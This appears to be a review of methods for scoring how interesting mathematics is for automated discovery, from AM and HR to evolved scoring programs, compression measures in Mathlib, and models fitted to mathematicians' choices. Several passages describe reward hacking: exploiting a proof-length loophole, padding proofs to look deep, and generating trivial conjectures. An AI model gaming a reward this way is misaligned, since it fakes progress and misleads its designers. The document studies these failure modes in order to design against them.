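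Lenat acknowledged that AM discovered no mathematics new to humanity on its own. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown later attributed this to AM's inability to find new rules of thumb for the fields it uncovered. For example, rules that work for sets are a poor guide to prime numbers. Haase wrote in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that the automated super-mathematicians AM had seemed to promise never appeared.

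Colton's program HR, from around 2000, used more general measures. It built new concepts with a small set of production rules and scored them on qualities such as novelty, simplicity and how many known objects they applied to. The same measures worked for numbers, graphs and finite algebras. HR still had to score concepts immediately, and Colton and colleagues note that it may only become clear much later how interesting a mathematical idea really is.

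### Evolving a measure of interest

Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, had a language model write the scoring rules. They built an environment called FERMAT, whose state is a graph of all the definitions, conjectures and theorems found so far. The agent has nine kinds of action for making definitions and four for making conjectures, and can use an automatic prover to settle a conjecture. One action turns "x times z equals y" into "some z exists such that x times z equals y", which defines divisibility.

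The agent receives a reward of 1 for each item it creates from a hidden list. For number theory, the list has 180 definitions, conjectures and theorems from a textbook. Another list has 67 items about a finite field, a number system with only 27 elements. Because these rewards are rare, the agent also needs an intrinsic reward, which is a short program that takes a new item and the current graph and returns an interest score. A method called EvoAbstract evolves this program:

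1. GPT-4o-mini reads some of the best scoring programs so far and writes new ones.
2. Each new program guides 16 runs in FERMAT, and the number of listed items found determines how good it is.
3. Every eight rounds, GPT-4o-mini extracts useful pieces of code from successful programs and stores them for reuse.
4. Four separate populations of programs evolve in this way for 64 rounds.

Without step 3, the method is essentially an earlier one called FunSearch. The table gives the average number of listed items found in a 60-second run from three starting points: zero, "add one" and equality; basic arithmetic; and the finite field.

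| What guided the agent | Zero and "add one" | Arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| HR's five measures, equally weighted | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Simplicity alone (fewest construction steps) | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Best of 64 programs by GPT-4o, without evolution | 8.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

Evolution clearly helped, especially when starting from arithmetic, where it found nearly three times as many items as the best hand-written measure. Storing code for reuse may not have helped at all. FunSearch did better than EvoAbstract, which stores code, from two of the three starting points, and EvoAbstract's lead from the third is small compared with the standard deviation of 10.5 across its four runs. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the stored code sped up early progress but later made the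 new programs too similar.

The comparison may have been unfair to one of the hand-written measures. The published formula for novelty gives a concept a higher score if many others have the same examples, which is the reverse of novelty. The evolved programs also had an advantage, because the same list was used to select them and to measure their final performance. A better test would evolve a program on one part of mathematics and score it on another.

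Starting from arithmetic, the agents discovered powers and prime numbers, but they found only 24 items on the list (13%) and seldom found its conjectures. The best programs also scored equality too highly, which filled the graph with redundant statements. By the time an agent reached primes, the graph was often too large for it to find the valuable next steps.

### Compression in a library of theorems

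Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compression Is All You Need* that the mathematics people value is the part that layers of definitions can make much shorter. Their model is ordinary place notation. Writing a million takes a million strokes in tally marks but only seven symbols in digits, because we have names for ten, a hundred, a thousand and so on.

They tested the idea on Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, which had about 464,000 items at the time. They took three measurements of each item:

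- Its wrapped length is the number of words and symbols in the item as written.
- Its unwrapped length is the number of basic terms left after replacing every name with its definition, over and over, until no names remain.
- Its depth is the longest chain of such replacements.

The typical wrapped length stayed between about 50 and 120 at nearly every depth, while the unwrapped length roughly doubled with each extra layer. One result in algebraic geometry would contain about 10¹⁰⁴ terms if written out in full.

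Aksenov and colleagues compare this pattern with two simple models. If the order of symbols doesn't matter, as with tally marks, a few names can shorten everything exponentially. If order does matter, there are 2ʳ strings of r binary symbols, and a modest number of names can't shorten most of them by much. Mathlib fits the order-free model. They conclude that human mathematics is a small, compressible part of everything that follows from the axioms.

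The data show that Mathlib is compressible, but not that compressibility makes mathematics interesting. Suppose someone defines a sequence of numbers, each equal to the previous one added to itself. Every definition is equally short, and the unwrapped length doubles at each step, so this dull sequence fits both patterns perfectly. The study compares Mathlib with abstract models, but the natural control would be a large collection of uninteresting theorems.

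Aksenov and colleagues propose two scores that could guide an agent:

T₀ = unwrapped length / wrapped length

I₀ = wrapped length of the proof / wrapped length of the statement

T₀ is high where definitions save a lot of writing, and an agent could track its average to stay in compressible regions. The series of doubled numbers would have an unlimited T₀. The researchers warn that T₀ could push an agent towards abstraction for its own sake. I₀ is high for theorems that are short to state and long to prove, such as Fermat's Last Theorem.

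I₀ also has a loophole, which the researchers describe. For any number k, there is a theorem stating that a given formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than k symbols. If k is an enormous number with a very short definition, the theorem can be stated briefly, but any proof within the system must have a length of at least about √k. An agent could produce such theorems endlessly and earn extremely high scores, though few people would want more than one.

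To address this, Aksenov and colleagues adapt PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. In their version, an imaginary reader usually moves from a theorem to one of the results it relies on, but sometimes jumps to a random item, chosen more often if it has a high T₀ and I₀. An item's new score is the share of time the reader spends there. Lemmas that support many highly compressed theorems would then score well, while isolated curiosities would gain little from other items. They left comparing these scores with human judgement for future work.

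### Which theorems mathematicians single out

Gangloff made a comparison of this kind eight months later, using 237,115 theorems from a newer version of Mathlib. He didn't ask mathematicians what they found interesting. He looked at what they had already singled out, in three ways:

- Contributors had listed 3,205 theorems as the main results of their files.
- Curators had put theorems on lists, such as a well-known list of 100 famous theorems.
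- The library's notes referred to 1,684 theorems by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem".

For each theorem, Gangloff calculated a set of features, including the length of the statement and proof, the depth of the results beneath it, and how many areas of mathematics the proof drew on. A simple statistical model then learned a weight for each feature. He tested the model on files it had not trained on, pairing a theorem that people had singled out with one from the same area that they had not. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model ranks the singled-out theorem higher, so guessing gives 50%.

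| What ranked the theorems | Main results | Curated lists | Named results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later use by other theorems | 58.1% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| Proof length / statement length | 68.5% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| Depth of earlier results | 72.5% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| All features known at proof time | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Language-model judge, shown the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| All features plus the judge | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

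The ratio of proof length to statement length, which is essentially I₀, is informative but misses a lot. Depth does better, as does the size of the proof with all its dependencies written out, which scores 72.3% for main results. This somewhat supports Aksenov and colleagues' emphasis on layers of definitions, but no single measure does as well as the full set of features.

The judge was a language model with 32 billion parameters that rated each theorem from 0 to 9 without seeing the theorem's name. It did worse than the features partly because it saw only the statement. When Gangloff also showed it the proofs for a subset of about 24,000 theorems, it did about as well as the features on main and named results. It did better than them on curated lists, probably because it had learned which theorems appear in textbooks and surveys.

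Ranking pairs of theorems is easier than finding good theorems in a large collection, where only one in 74 is a listed main result. If the scores for listed and unlisted theorems follow bell curves of equal width, and a model ranks 78.3% of pairs correctly, then about one in eight of its top 3,205 theorems would be a listed result. That is nine times the rate expected by chance, but most of the top-ranked theorems would still be unlisted.

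### Compression gain and surprise

Gangloff's measures of later use included a version of compression progress in which the stored data is the library. The saving from stating a theorem once is

(number of proofs that use it − 1) × length of its proof − length of its statement

If six proofs use a theorem with a 100-symbol proof and a 10-symbol statement, the library saves 490 symbols. Adding this saving and the other measures of later use to the features known at proof time changed the scores by at most 0.3 percentage points. This is probably because proofs use routine lemmas constantly, so a fact about adding zero may save more text than a famous theorem that completes a line of research.

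Surprise did even worse. On curated lists, ranking theorems by how improbable their statements were under a general language model put the singled-out theorem first in only 29.8% of pairs. An agent rewarded for improbable statements would therefore mostly move away from the theorems on these lists. This doesn't prove that people dislike surprising mathematics, because well-known theorems tend to use familiar terms and the language model had probably been trained on many of them.

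### One shared set of weights

Mathematicians might disagree so much about what is interesting that no single score could serve them. To measure this, Gangloff gave all three groups a shared set of weights, plus a separate adjustment for each group. The shared weights alone ranked 75.8% of pairs correctly for main results, compared with 78.3% when he included the adjustment. Since guessing gives 50%, the share of the signal they keep is

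(75.8 − 50) / (78.3 − 50) = 91%

The share was 99% for curated lists and 98% for named results. The shared weights raise a theorem's score if its proof is long relative to its statement, rests on a deep chain of results, and draws on several areas. Explicit hypotheses and novelty relative to earlier theorems also raise the score.

Giving each area of mathematics, such as algebra or probability, its own weights made the predictions slightly worse, which suggests that specialists in different areas value similar things. Individual authors did have stable tastes. Gangloff looked at which results authors chose to state in the introductions of their research papers, and found that two halves of an author's work agreed four to six times more than random papers from the same field. These differences between authors were small compared with the tastes they shared.

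The weights also partly carried over to other libraries. In Metamath, a library with a different logic and community, they ranked the theorems on the list of 100 almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath itself (76.9% against 77.8%). They failed on named elementary laws, such as the commutative law, which they ranked below ordinary theorems more than half the time. Such laws are short and build on very little, but much of mathematics depends on them.

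### Past taste and new fields

People single out theorems for reasons other than interest. A teacher may choose one because it is easy to prove in class, and a famous author's results attract more citations. Gangloff argues that these distortions differ between the groups, so a pattern found in every group probably reflects more than the distortions. But people in all the groups learned from much the same textbooks, and he calls the result agreement within a culture, not objective interest.

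He also tested whether the model could predict curators' later choices. When it was trained on the curated lists as they stood at four dates in 2024 and 2025, it ranked theorems that curators added later above others in 80–85% of pairs. Most of the additions were classical results that mathematicians had admired for decades, so the test shows that the model can predict which established results curators will add. That is easier than recognising the start of a new field.

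New fields often begin with new definitions, and the features were much weaker at judging these. They ranked main definitions above others in only 60.9% of pairs, compared with 54.9% for the language-model judge and 67.7% for later use, which had been useless for theorems. The form of a definition did little to help predict how widely people would use it. AM had stalled at a similar point, when it entered new fields without rules for judging what it found there.

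The model also has trouble telling a theorem from duller variants of it. Gangloff had a language model write such variants for 1,467 theorems, including special cases and weaker statements, and kept the ones that a prover could prove. Without clues from the surrounding text, the feature-based model picked the original in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for guessing. That advantage disappeared on types of variant it hadn't trained on. When special cases were the new type, it ranked the special case above the original 84% of the time. An agent exploring around a good theorem would generate many such variants.

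### The machine's progress or people's choices

A reward for the machine's own progress needs no record of human taste, so it could in principle lead to new fields, but it also depends on what is hard for that machine. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), a system learns by proposing conjectures that it can only just prove, and then trying to prove them. When the system worked in arithmetic without a technique for learning from failed proofs, it drifted into trivial conjectures, many of which concluded that 0 = 0 after a list of unnecessary assumptions. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) adds a small reward for longer statements as a rough measure of complexity, and unnecessary assumptions would earn that reward too.

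Fitting the reward to human choices would rule out most of these conjectures, because their proofs are short and shallow. EvoAbstract already does this to some extent. Its rewards came from textbook items, so people's choices shaped its measure, although Gangloff describes the measure as learned independently of what people select.

An agent can exploit a fitted reward too. The mathematicians who wrote Mathlib weren't trying to raise Gangloff's score, but an agent would be. It could leave its proofs long and roundabout to make its theorems look deeper. A designer could reduce this problem by shortening each proof before scoring it. *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (2024) suggests generating a wide range of interesting conjectures instead of searching for the single highest-scoring one. That would also limit the damage from errors in the score,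 since the top-scoring statement is the most likely to have a score inflated by an error.

An agent could use one kind of reward for theorems and the other for definitions. Features fitted to human choices work fairly well for judging theorems as soon as the agent proves them, but a definition's usefulness takes time to become clear. Gangloff suggests that an agent keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by what it helps to prove. OMNI combined human taste and learning progress in a similar way for games.

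*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* offers the alternative of choosing a natural class of problems, such as solving equations, and rewarding the agent for getting better at them. Much as in a sealed audit, people choose the problems and the agent is free to invent any concepts that help. Such a reward could have favoured complex numbers in the sixteenth century, when they looked like nonsense but helped to solve cubic equations. Like any audit, though, it would miss the value of questions nobody thought to include.
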